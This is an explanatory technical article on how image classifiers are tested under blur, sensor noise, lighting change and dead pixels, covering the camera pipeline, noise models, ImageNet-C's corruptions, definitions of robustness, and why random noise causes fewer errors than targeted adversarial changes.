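# Testing image classifiers under blur, noise, lighting change and dead pixels

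## What a perturbation test measures and how a picture reaches the classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "school bus". A perturbation test measures how often the program still picks the right category when the photograph is darker, blurrier or noisier than usual, or comes from a sensor with faulty pixels. A perturbation is any change to the photograph that leaves the correct category the same. Engineers care about this because classifiers are used in cars, factories and surveillance systems, where cameras are exposed to darkness, vibration and wear, while the usual test sets contain mostly good pictures.

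The classifier takes in a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and outputs a probability for each category. The most probable category is its answer. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs for which that answer matches the correct label. Researchers often call this "top-1 accuracy" to distinguish it from top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correctly classified if its label is among the five most probable categories. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images for testing.

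A classifier's high accuracy on clean images does not show how well it handles degraded ones. Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017), in *Dirty Pixels*, measured the blur and noise of a Nexus 5 phone camera and simulated both on the ImageNet validation images. Inception-v4, one of the best networks of the time, classified 80.2% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45.5% with the noise of a scene lit at 3 lux, far dimmer than an ordinary room, and to 67.6% with only the blur from the edge of the phone's lens. With both, it fell to 19.7%, a loss of about 61 points, although the separate losses add up to only 47. Inception-v4 is an old network, so its exact losses are now mainly of historical interest.

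### From the scene to the classifier

Lighting change starts in the scene, which sends out more or less light. The lens opening and exposure time then determine how much of that light reaches the sensor, so a jammed shutter affects the image much as a change in the weather does. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, sort vehicle camera faults by component and list brightness failures under the lens. Blur also starts at this stage, where an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of the scene over a small patch, and a camera or subject that moves during the exposure smears it along a line.

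The sensor behind the lens is a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge. Photodiodes can't distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover each one with a colour filter, and each pixel records only one colour. The filters usually follow the Bayer pattern, which has two green, one red and one blue in every block of four.

Noise at the sensor has two main sources. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number fluctuates from one moment to the next even under a steady lamp (shot noise). The electronics add further fluctuations when they read out the charge (read noise). In a dim scene, the camera amplifies the weak signal, which also amplifies the noise. The sensor can also have defective pixels. A dead pixel gives no signal, a stuck one gives a fixed wrong value, and a hot one reads too bright.

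Diamond and colleagues put most of this into one line. For each colour channel,

$$y = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{Poisson}(k * x/\alpha) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the light from the scene and $k$ is the lens blur, which the operation $*$ applies by spreading each point. The Poisson term is the photon noise, with its scale set by $\alpha$, and the normal term $\mathcal{N}$ is the read noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Clipping keeps each pixel between black and white. The blur acts on the light before the noise enters.

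The sensor produces a raw image, which the image signal processor (ISP) turns into a picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical sequence of steps. The ISP subtracts the small signal that the sensor gives even in darkness. It fills in each faulty pixel from its neighbours, using a list of faulty pixels (the defect map) compiled for that sensor at the factory. It brightens the darker corners. Demosaicing then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are estimated rather than measured. After that, the ISP corrects for the colour of the lighting, converts and adjusts the colours, fits the wide range of raw brightness into the 256 or so levels of an ordinary image file (tone mapping), reduces noise, resizes and compresses. Makers vary the order and keep many of the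 algorithms secret.

Any of these steps can hide a fault or make it worse. A dead pixel on the defect map is corrected early, but one that died after the camera left the factory may reach demosaicing, which then uses its false value to estimate colours at neighbouring pixels. Noise reduction can remove fine texture along with the grain.

*RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the camera chain matters to robot controllers by varying exposure, noise, colour, tone and bit depth one at a time in a simulated chain and counting how often the controllers completed their tasks. Exposure mattered most and bit depth least. Some controllers worked about as well with three bits per colour, which gives eight levels, as with full bit depth. This ranking may not carry over to classifiers.

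Many classifiers accept only small images, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, so larger photographs must be shrunk first. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 replaces each block of roughly 18 by 18 pixels with a single pixel. If the software averages the block, a single dead pixel almost vanishes and independent noise falls by a factor of up to 18. If it keeps only one pixel from each block, neither happens. A blur of "three pixels" is therefore hard to interpret unless the test report says whether the tester applied it before or after shrinking.

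### Why most tests alter the finished picture

All these faults arise before or inside the ISP, yet most tests apply them after it. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) criticises earlier robustness benchmarks for this. Tests do this mostly because ImageNet consists of finished pictures and labelled raw collections are tiny by comparison. PASCAL RAW, which Cui and colleagues use for object detection, has 4,259 images.

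Suppose the ISP's final curve is a plain power law with exponent 1/2.2, close to what ordinary screens expect. Halving the light in the scene then multiplies each finished pixel value by 0.73. A tester who takes the shortcut of halving the finished values instead simulates a drop to about 22% of the light. With a pure power law, the resulting picture is still one that some level of light could produce, and only the stated size of the change is wrong. But real tone curves bend differently in shadows and highlights, and *Rawgment* (Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues, 2022) points out that changing brightness after such a curve produces pictures that no level of light could have produced.

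Blurring a finished picture causes a similar problem because it smears the read noise along with everything else, which makes the result too clean. In a real moving shot, the motion smears only the incoming light, and the camera adds read noise afterwards at full strength. Yoshimura and colleagues studied training a person detector, not testing classifiers, but the same physics applies.

Applying the perturbations to raw data solves only part of this problem. Cui and colleagues simulate low light, blur, noise and sensor damage in raw data, but deliberately leave out faults of the ISP itself, such as a wrong colour correction.

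### Three meanings of "robust"

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes three properties that people tend to conflate under the word "robust". If $f$ is the classifier and $(x,y)$ is an image with its correct label, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary test images, then clean accuracy is $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$, the probability of a right answer.

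Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy over a set $C$ of corruption functions, each of which degrades an image without regard to which classifier will receive it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

The tester applies each corruption to all the images, measures accuracy, and averages the results over corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the average to reflect how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark gives fifteen kinds equal weight, so fog counts as much as JPEG compression. A published score therefore depends a good deal on which corruptions the benchmark's designers chose.

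Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that survives the worst small change:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p<b\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern added to the pixels and $b$ is the budget, a small limit on the pattern's size. An image counts as correct only if no pattern within the budget produces a wrong answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the formula with the search for the worst $\delta$ outside the probability. Taken literally, that means one pattern for all images, whereas the usual attack computes a new pattern for each image. Testers cannot try every pattern, so they run a search algorithm and count the images for which it finds no pattern that causes a wrong answer. The measured figure can therefore be higher than the true one, but not lower.

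Prediction stability drops the correct label altogether. For a set $\mathcal{E}$ of mild changes $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x))\big]$$

which is how often the answer stays the same, right or wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this "perturbation robustness", a confusing name given how widely people use the word "perturbation".

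A classifier's scores on these measures can differ widely, as a toy case shows. Suppose there are ten photographs, five of cats and five of dogs, and a broken classifier that always answers "cat". Its clean accuracy, corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are all 50%, because no change to the pixels changes its answer. Its prediction stability is 100% for the same reason. A second classifier labels all ten correctly and gets nine right after a mild blur, but gets every one wrong when an attacker alters the pixels with a pattern computed to fool it. With blur as the only corruption, it scores 90% on corruption robustness, 90% on stability and zero on adversarial robustness.

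Real networks show the same pattern. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, with one given adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The attack used in the test could change each pixel value by at most a thousandth of the full range.

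| ResNet-50 | Clean images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 39.2% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 29.1% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training more than tripled the network's accuracy under attack but made it worse at everything else. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) had already concluded, in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, that the two kinds of robustness are independent. On a five-category subset of ImageNet, an ordinary network kept on average 85% of its clean accuracy under ten common perturbations, and adversarially trained networks kept about the same. Their conclusion fits these averages better than it fits the individual perturbations. One of the adversarially trained networks kept 95% of its clean accuracy under noise, compared with 81% for the ordinary network, but only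 75% under reduced contrast, compared with 87%.

Distribution shift is broader than any of these and covers every difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Blur and noise that were absent from training are one such difference. Another arises when a classifier trained on European road signs is used in Japan. That difference exists even in clear, well-lit images, so a test with blur and noise will not reveal it.

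### Running a sweep

A sweep tests a classifier as the strength of an alteration increases step by step, which gives a curve instead of the single number from one altered test set. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) reports an early sweep that still serves as a template.

1. Choose labelled images that the model did not train on. Dodge and Karam took 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each category.
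2. Choose a perturbation and a program that applies it. They used blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression, each on its own.
3. Choose the strengths. Their noise had a standard deviation from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and their blur a width from 1 to 9 in steps of 1.
4. Run the model on every altered copy and count the right answers. They did this for four networks.
5. Plot accuracy against strength, with the clean accuracy as the starting point.

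The third step involves the most judgement. Laugros and colleagues suggest starting with a barely altered image and raising the strength of the change. The range begins where an ordinary network's accuracy starts to drop and ends where the change visibly bothers a person. This rule is sensible, but it makes the bottom of the range depend on one particular network and the top on a person's judgement. Dodge and Karam also ran trials first. They found almost no loss in accuracy for JPEG compression between quality 100 and quality 20, so they focused on the range from 20 down to 2.

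The networks' accuracy fell quickly under blur and noise but stayed fairly steady under compression and loss of contrast. At a noise level of 90, their average accuracy was under 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

Small studies of this kind became more common in the mid-2010s. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) covered motion blur, defocus blur, noise and a combination of them, on both handwritten digits and natural images. The same year, Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial image recognition service fail by adding scattered wrong pixels, and Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people on noisy pictures. The results were hard to compare because each study used different images, distortions and strengths. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a common benchmark, ImageNet-C, a public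 set of corrupted ImageNet images. Other groups soon built counterparts for handwritten digits and street scenes. Some researchers have since applied the alterations earlier in the camera chain, including Cui and colleagues in 2025 for object detection and Liu and colleagues in 2026 for robots.

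## Lighting change and sensor noise

In dim light, a photograph becomes darker, visibly noisier or both, depending on how much the camera amplifies the signal. Photographs taken at dusk are usually somewhat darker and somewhat noisier, but most sweeps treat brightness and noise as separate perturbations. Darkening a clean picture simulates an underexposed photograph, while adding noise to a well-lit picture simulates one where the camera amplified the signal to compensate for dim light.

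### Photons, gain and read noise

Suppose a pixel collects $N$ photons on average during an exposure. The actual count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the typical deviation is $\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average signal divided by this deviation:

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}}=\sqrt{N}$$

With 10,000 photons, the count typically varies by about 100, or 1%, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 100. With 100 photons, it varies by about 10, or 10%, so a hundredfold loss of light cuts the ratio tenfold, to 10. Longer exposures follow the same rule. *Enabling Fast and Accurate Neutral Atom Readout through Image Denoising* (2025), which concerns photographs of single atoms, notes that the ratio grows only with the square root of the exposure time, so doubling the ratio takes an exposure four times as long.

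Engineers can reduce read noise by cooling the sensor or improving its electronics, but *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains that the shot noise of ordinary light can't fall below the Poisson level. If the read noise is $\sigma_r$, in the same units as the photon count, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N+\sigma_r^2}}$$

A read noise of 5 electrons barely changes the signal-to-noise ratio of 100 at 10,000 photons, but it lowers the ratio from 10 to 8.9 at 100 photons and from 3.2 to 1.7 at 10 photons. Read noise therefore matters mainly in near-darkness and in deep shadows.

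The camera then multiplies the count by a gain $K$, which photographers control through the ISO setting. *LiteKD-Net* (2026), a method for removing noise from phone pictures, uses the formula

$$y_1 = K\,\mathrm{Poisson}(y_0/K)$$

where $y_0$ is the value between 0 and 1 that the pixel would have without noise. The result has mean $y_0$ and variance $Ky_0$. This is the photon term of the formula by Diamond and colleagues, with $K$ in place of $\alpha$, and read noise and clipping follow as they do there.

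Suppose the brightest value a camera can record corresponds to 20,000 photons in good light, so $K$ is 1/20,000. A pixel at half that brightness receives 10,000 photons, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels out of 255. If the light becomes 100 times dimmer, the camera can raise $K$ to 1/200. The pixel now receives 100 photons and still averages 0.5, but its noise has grown to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Comparing only the average brightness of the two pictures would not reveal this change.

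Researchers model read noise with different distributions. *ELVIS* (2025), a method for picking out objects in dark video, uses a normal distribution. It also models the rounding of pixel values to a limited number of levels and the faint horizontal or vertical bands that some cameras produce at high ISO. *LiteKD-Net* instead uses a Tukey–lambda distribution, which can produce large deviations more often. These would appear as isolated specks, so a test with purely normal noise may contain too few of them.

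### Simulating the changes on a finished picture

Most sweeps alter the finished image's values directly, without modelling the photon count. In the table, $x$ is one colour value between 0 and 1, $z$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, $m$ is the average value in the picture, and "clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1.

| Perturbation | Formula | Example | Result for $x=0.8$ |
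|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness scaling | $\mathrm{clip}(bx)$ | $b=1.5$ | 1.2, clipped to 1 |
| Brightness shift | $\mathrm{clip}(x+c)$ | $c=-0.3$ | 0.5 |
| Contrast | $\mathrm{clip}(m+k(x-m))$ | $m=0.5,\ k=0.4$ | 0.62 |
| Gamma | $x^{\gamma}$ | $\gamma=2$ | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | $\mathrm{clip}(x+sz)$ | $s=0.1,\ z=-1.5$ | 0.65 |
| Shot noise | $\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{Poisson}(qx)/q)$ | $q=60$, a draw of 42 | 0.7 |
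| Impulse noise | 0 or 1 with probability $p/2$ each, otherwise $x$ | $p=0.09$ | 0.8 in 91% of cases |

Scaling pixel values preserves their ratios until some values are clipped. Shifting the values preserves their differences, and a positive shift turns black areas grey. Lowering the contrast pulls every value towards the average. Gamma changes the values between pure black and pure white but leaves those two unchanged, so it never needs clipping.

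Brightening destroys more information than darkening does. If one pixel has the value 0.7 and its neighbour 0.8, scaling by 1.5 turns both into 1, the maximum, and the difference between them can't be recovered. Halving them gives 0.35 and 0.4, and doubling those values restores the originals. Darkening also loses some information, because an ordinary image file has only 256 levels and a factor of 0.1 squeezes them into about 26. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) used factors from 0.1 to 15 on traffic signs, and at 15 everything above 0.07 turns white.

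The strength of Gaussian noise is easy to misread because some papers give a standard deviation and others a variance, on a scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. A variance of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale means a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.224$, or about 57 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A tester who mistook 0.05 for the standard deviation would add noise with a standard deviation of only about 13 grey levels.

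*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) calls a noise variance of 0.05 realistic, although it cut the networks' accuracy to about 18% on handwritten digits and 63% on small colour photographs. That is a lot of noise for a camera. It gives a mid-grey pixel a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.2, which shot noise would produce at about five photons if pixel values were proportional to light. Clipping also raises the average value of a black pixel by about 23 grey levels, because the negative half of the draws become 0 while the positive ones remain. A noise test on pictures with a black background is therefore partly a test of brightness and contrast.

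The ImageNet-C noise is also strong. The Python library yamle includes a copy of the released code, adapted to handle several image sizes and to use a different motion-blur routine. For full-size pictures, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5, or from 20 to 97 grey levels. The shot-noise setting $q$, the number of photons a white pixel would receive, falls from 60 to 3. At $q=3$, a pixel with a value of 0.8 receives 2.4 photons on average, and its new value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. It turns white 43% of the time and black 9% of the time. Impulse noise replaces between 3% and 27% of the colour values. Because it affects red, green and blue separately, about 61% of pixels have at least one wrong colour value at severity 5.

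A calculation that follows the camera more closely gives a sense of scale. If the tone curve is a plain power law with exponent 1/2.2, a finished value of 0.5 corresponds to 0.22 of the maximum light, or about 4,350 photons for the camera with a capacity of 20,000. With a read noise of 5, the finished pixel varies by roughly one grey level. Cutting the light a hundredfold leaves 44 photons. If the same read noise is added and the result is multiplied by 100 before the tone curve is applied, the variation rises to about 11 grey levels. Without that multiplication, the pixel would darken from 128 to about 16.

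Even this hundredfold loss of light produces only about half the noise of severity 1, ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian setting. Averaging the picture down to 224 pixels would reduce the noise further. The comparison depends on the sensor, since a phone with much smaller pixels would be noisier, but severity 1 is clearly noisier than a slightly grainy snapshot.

### ImageNet-C never darkens a picture

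Hendrycks and Dietterich explain their brightness corruption by saying that brightness varies with daylight, but their code, as included in yamle, only brightens images. It converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where "value" is the largest of the three colour numbers. It then adds between 0.1 (severity 1) and 0.5 (severity 5) to the value, clips the result at 1 and converts the pixel back. A classifier's brightness score on ImageNet-C is therefore no evidence of how it performs at dusk. Similarly, the contrast corruption only lowers contrast, multiplying each pixel's difference from the average by between 0.4 and 0.05.

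The corruption is also a poor model of overexposure. A longer exposure would multiply the light at every pixel by the same factor, but the corruption brightens dark pixels by a larger factor than bright ones. For example, an orange pixel might have red, green and blue levels of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding 0.5 to its value and clipping gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25, a factor of 1.25. A darker pixel of the same hue, at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, a factor of 6. A black pixel, which would stay black in a longer exposure, becomes mid-grey, so the result looks more like stray light spread across the lens.

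### How much accuracy classifiers lose

In *AQuA*, Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021) both darkened and brightened ImageNet pictures by varying amounts, among other distortions, and measured the accuracy of ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. Accuracy was 90% at a brightness index of 1, which leaves the picture unchanged. It fell in both directions, but sharply once the index passed about 1.25. Four other classifiers behaved similarly. The 90% is probably top-5 accuracy, since ResNet-101's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is usually in the high 70s.

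Clipping is a likely reason for the sudden drop. If the index is a plain multiplier, 1.25 turns every value above 0.8 white, and 1.5 does the same to every value above two thirds. Small increases affect only the brightest areas, such as sky or white fur, while larger ones begin to erase the object. Paul and colleagues found that blur, in contrast, reduced accuracy almost linearly from the slightest amount.

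They ran these tests because they wanted a program that discards bad video frames at the camera. Existing programs for rating image quality imitate human opinion, and their ratings correlated only weakly with a classifier's confidence in the correct category. For motion blur, the correlation was 0.1 with BRISQUE, a widely used rating program. Paul and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the harm to the classifier instead. For each training picture, they computed

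$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\Big[(C_i+R_i)_{\text{original}}-(C_i+R_i)_{\text{distorted}}\Big]$$

where $M$ is a set of classifiers, $C_i$ is classifier $i$'s confidence in the correct category, and $R_i$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as that category drops down its ranking. With 1,000 categories, dropping from first place to second changes $R_i$ by only 0.001. A drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 changes the score by 0.6, so near the top of the ranking this is mostly a measure of lost confidence. In a face-recognition system, filtering frames this way cut false positives by 17%, three times the reduction with BRISQUE. An engineer who looks through a set of degraded pictures can't reliably guess which ones the classifier will get wrong.

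Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary Inception v3 network on the ImageNet-C corruptions. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, they report accuracies averaged over the five severities, which allow a comparison between noise and brightness.

| Corruption | Accuracy of Inception v3 |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 68.6% |
| Contrast | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% |
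| Shot noise | 38.7% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% |

The benchmark's designers chose the strength of each corruption, so the table doesn't prove that noise is worse than overexposure in general. The three noise rows may also be largely redundant. Laugros and colleagues trained each network on Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise, which grows with pixel brightness. Each network kept at least 96% of its clean accuracy under the two kinds it had not trained on.

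Ford and colleagues also found that the file format can affect measured accuracy. An Inception v3 trained with noise classified 57% of pictures correctly at the strongest Gaussian setting when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% on the published ImageNet-C files. Those files contain the same kind of noise but were lightly compressed as JPEGs, a difference people can hardly see. Two laboratories could therefore report very different results for "Gaussian noise, severity 5" without either making a mistake.

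*Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) simulates low light by scaling each test picture to a chosen light level and drawing a Poisson photon count for every pixel, without read noise. A small network trained on clean pictures lost its accuracy as the number of photons fell. The paper concludes that no classifier could recognise the dimmest pictures, because the information is no longer there. This must be true at some light level, since a picture made of no photons shows nothing, but the accuracy of one network trained only on clean pictures can't show where that level is. A network trained on dim pictures might still work at somewhat lower light levels than this one did.

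### Real photographs at different exposures

Some researchers now vary the lighting and camera settings instead of editing the image file. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed 1,000 small ImageNet pictures and photographed them under six lighting arrangements. For each picture and arrangement, they took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, combining three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three lens openings. They published the resulting 192,000 photographs as ImageNet-ES Diverse. The earlier ImageNet-ES used pictures shown on a monitor under only two lighting conditions (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025). Because a monitor emits its own light, its appearance depends much less on the light in the room than a print's does.

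Across the manual settings, the light reaching the sensor varies by a factor of about 2,560 between the slowest shutter with the widest aperture and the fastest shutter with the narrowest. ISO adds another factor of 64 in amplification. Many of the photographs must therefore be nearly black or nearly white, and an average over all of them mostly measures how a classifier handles poor exposure. The settings also allow noise to vary while brightness stays the same. A camera that collects 64 times less light and amplifies it 64 times more takes an equally bright picture with a signal-to-noise ratio at least eight times worse.

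Baek and colleagues used the photographs to test Lens, a program that takes several shots and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. They report accuracy gains of up to 47.58% over other approaches and argue that the best exposure for a classifier differs from the best one for a person.

A replication casts doubt on part of this. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) rephotographed 20 of the same source pictures in four ways, varying the print size and zoom, with five light levels and the same grid of manual settings. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 model configurations. "Best setting" means the researchers chose the best of the 27 exposures for each picture and model after looking at the answers.

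| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Average manual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% | 19.8% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 31.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed | 60.9% | 59.5% | 37.4% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 56.4% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed | 87.6% | 87.0% | 58.9% | 95.8% |

With automatic exposure, accuracy ranged from 28% to 88% on the same 20 source pictures. Lens scored far higher than automatic exposure on the original benchmark but slightly lower on all four new sets. Yuan and colleagues note that the original automatic shots are noticeably darker and blurrier than theirs. The sample is small and the lighting in the two studies doesn't match exactly, but the low scores on ImageNet-ES Diverse can't be attributed to lighting alone.

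Their data also hint that classifiers tolerate large changes in brightness when the picture is otherwise clear. For each set, the researchers picked the manual exposure that did best overall and used it at all five lamp settings, from 1% to 100%. On the large prints, this fixed exposure scored 86.7%, about the same as automatic exposure. The average could not have exceeded 80% if the classifiers had failed on every picture at the 1% setting, so they must have recognised some pictures even there, at an exposure that also worked under much stronger light.

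Yuan and colleagues then photographed real objects (a model dog, a model frog and two model cars) under weak reflected light, front light and backlight. ResNet-50 was right half the time with automatic exposure and every time with the best manual setting. The pilot has only 12 combinations of object and light, so one combination can move a score by eight points. The best setting also came from 288 candidates, so some of its correct answers could easily be luck. The pilot does show that automatic exposure often failed where the same camera could have taken a good enough picture.

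Lighting changes also affect newer models that combine vision and language, though other perturbations usually hurt them more. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested several on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images. A mild brightness change lowered the score of Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for mild frosted-glass blur. At the middle and high strengths, brightness was no longer among the model's five most harmful changes, which were mainly blur, resampling and distortion of shape. The order could differ for ordinary photographs, because exam questions often include diagrams and small print, which blur makes illegible but a brightness change may not. In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) tested such models on captions and questions about pictures. They varied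 lighting, motion blur and compression, and described the last two as especially damaging.

### Why random noise does less harm than a targeted change

A targeted change too small to see can change a classifier's answer, even though noise that ruins the picture for a person may not. The reason is mostly geometric. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, so the space for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 224\times224\times3 = 150{,}528$ dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer, and an error occurs when a change moves the point across a boundary.

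Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from the picture. An attacker who knows where it is can move straight towards it and needs a change of length just over $r$. Random noise with standard deviation $s$ in every value moves in all directions at once. Only its component towards the boundary matters, and that component is a single normal draw with standard deviation $s$. The probability of an error is therefore

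$$\Phi(-r/s)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $t$. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, but it does determine the length of the whole noise vector, which is close to $s\sqrt{n}$, or about $388s$ here.

When $r=1$ and $s=0.5$, the noise causes an error with probability $\Phi(-2)$, about 2.3%, although its length is about 194. Nearly all of that length lies in directions that don't lead to the boundary. A targeted change just over length 1 always causes an error. If that change is spread evenly over the picture, it alters each colour value by about 1/388, or two thirds of a grey level.

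Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived this square-root gap for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended it to boundaries that are only roughly flat near the picture, and to other kinds of noise. One of these is correlated noise, in which the errors in neighbouring pixels vary together. This result matters for cameras because bands and the blotches that remain after noise reduction are correlated in this way, whereas the Gaussian noise in most sweeps is not. Correlated noise concentrates its length in fewer directions. If the classifier is sensitive to those directions, the gap shrinks and weaker noise is enough to cause errors.

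Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial attacks with random changes to the same pictures. Their attack on ResNet-50 succeeded for 94.2% of the ImageNet pictures they tried. For each picture where it succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long as the attack. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error for only 2.5% of these pictures. For simpler networks that told two CIFAR-10 categories apart, the share was about 41%. CIFAR-10 pictures have only 3,072 dimensions, so more of a random change's length falls along the direction that causes an error.

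Both shares are higher than a perfectly flat boundary would allow. On ImageNet, a random change ten times as long as the attack's typically covers about 3% of the distance to a flat boundary, and 2,000 attempts would practically never cross it. For the pictures that did flip, either the boundary bends towards them or the attack missed a closer error.

### What errors in noise reveal about attacks

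Ford and colleagues turned the argument round and used errors in noise to predict how close the nearest attack should be. If noise of strength $s$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, a flat boundary must lie at distance

$$r=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

In a worked example for CIFAR-10, with $s=0.1$ and an error rate of 1% on noisy copies, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

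They then tested real networks. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. They concluded that adversarial perturbations need no special explanation, since a network that makes some errors in noise should also have errors close to the original picture. Making a network more robust to either noise or adversarial perturbations should therefore help with the other. They also proposed testing accuracy in noise as an easy check on supposed defences against attacks. Several published defences that later failed had not improved accuracy in noise.

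Part of this is a theorem that holds for any classifier. For a given error rate in Gaussian noise, the nearest error is at most as far from a typical noisy picture as it would be with a flat boundary. The theorem covers only distances from noisy pictures, so the claim about clean pictures rests on the experiments, which include exceptions. For one photograph of a panda, the flat model predicted an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at the predicted wrong category found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong category found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. In another case, adversarial training on handwritten digits improved resistance to small attacks without improving accuracy in noise.

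The link is weaker still for corruptions other than noise. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the strongest loss of contrast, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, while the ordinary one scored 85.7%. Laugros and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of robustness are independent therefore conflicts less with this work than the titles suggest. Ford and colleagues have good evidence for a link between attacks and Gaussian noise, but their contrast and fog results are evidence against extending it to all corruptions.

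Sutton and colleagues argue that random noise is an inefficient way to find or remove weakness to attacks. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with large noise reduced accuracy without making attacks much harder, though Ford and colleagues did find a moderate benefit from such training. A geometric calculation supports Sutton and colleagues on testing. If a classifier gets 1,000 noisy copies of a picture right at $s=0.1$, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. If the decision boundary is flat, it is then at least 0.27 away from the picture. An attack of that length, spread over a 224 by 224 picture, changes each colour value by less than a fifth of a grey level. A noise test without errors therefore rules out only the very smallest attacks, although errors in noise are evidence that attacks exist.

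The size of a lighting change is also a poor guide to how much it will reduce accuracy. At severity 3, the ImageNet-C brightness corruption adds 0.3 to each colour value of a grey pixel, unless the value clips. This is a larger change than the Gaussian noise at the same severity, which has a standard deviation of 0.18, yet brightness reduced Inception v3's accuracy far less. Training photographs vary a lot in brightness, so the network has presumably learned to ignore much of that variation. Testing across noise levels therefore can't replace testing across lighting levels, even if the changes are matched for size.

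### What a single brightness factor leaves out

Real light rarely changes by the same factor everywhere. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), which introduced ImageNet-ES, gives the example of a bright overhead lamp that casts a strong shadow and changes how an object looks. If one half of a face receives eight times as much light as the other, no global factor can produce that picture from an evenly lit one, because it scales both halves equally and leaves their ratio unchanged until pixel values clip. A shadow also adds an edge that isn't part of the object, and a classifier may respond to it.

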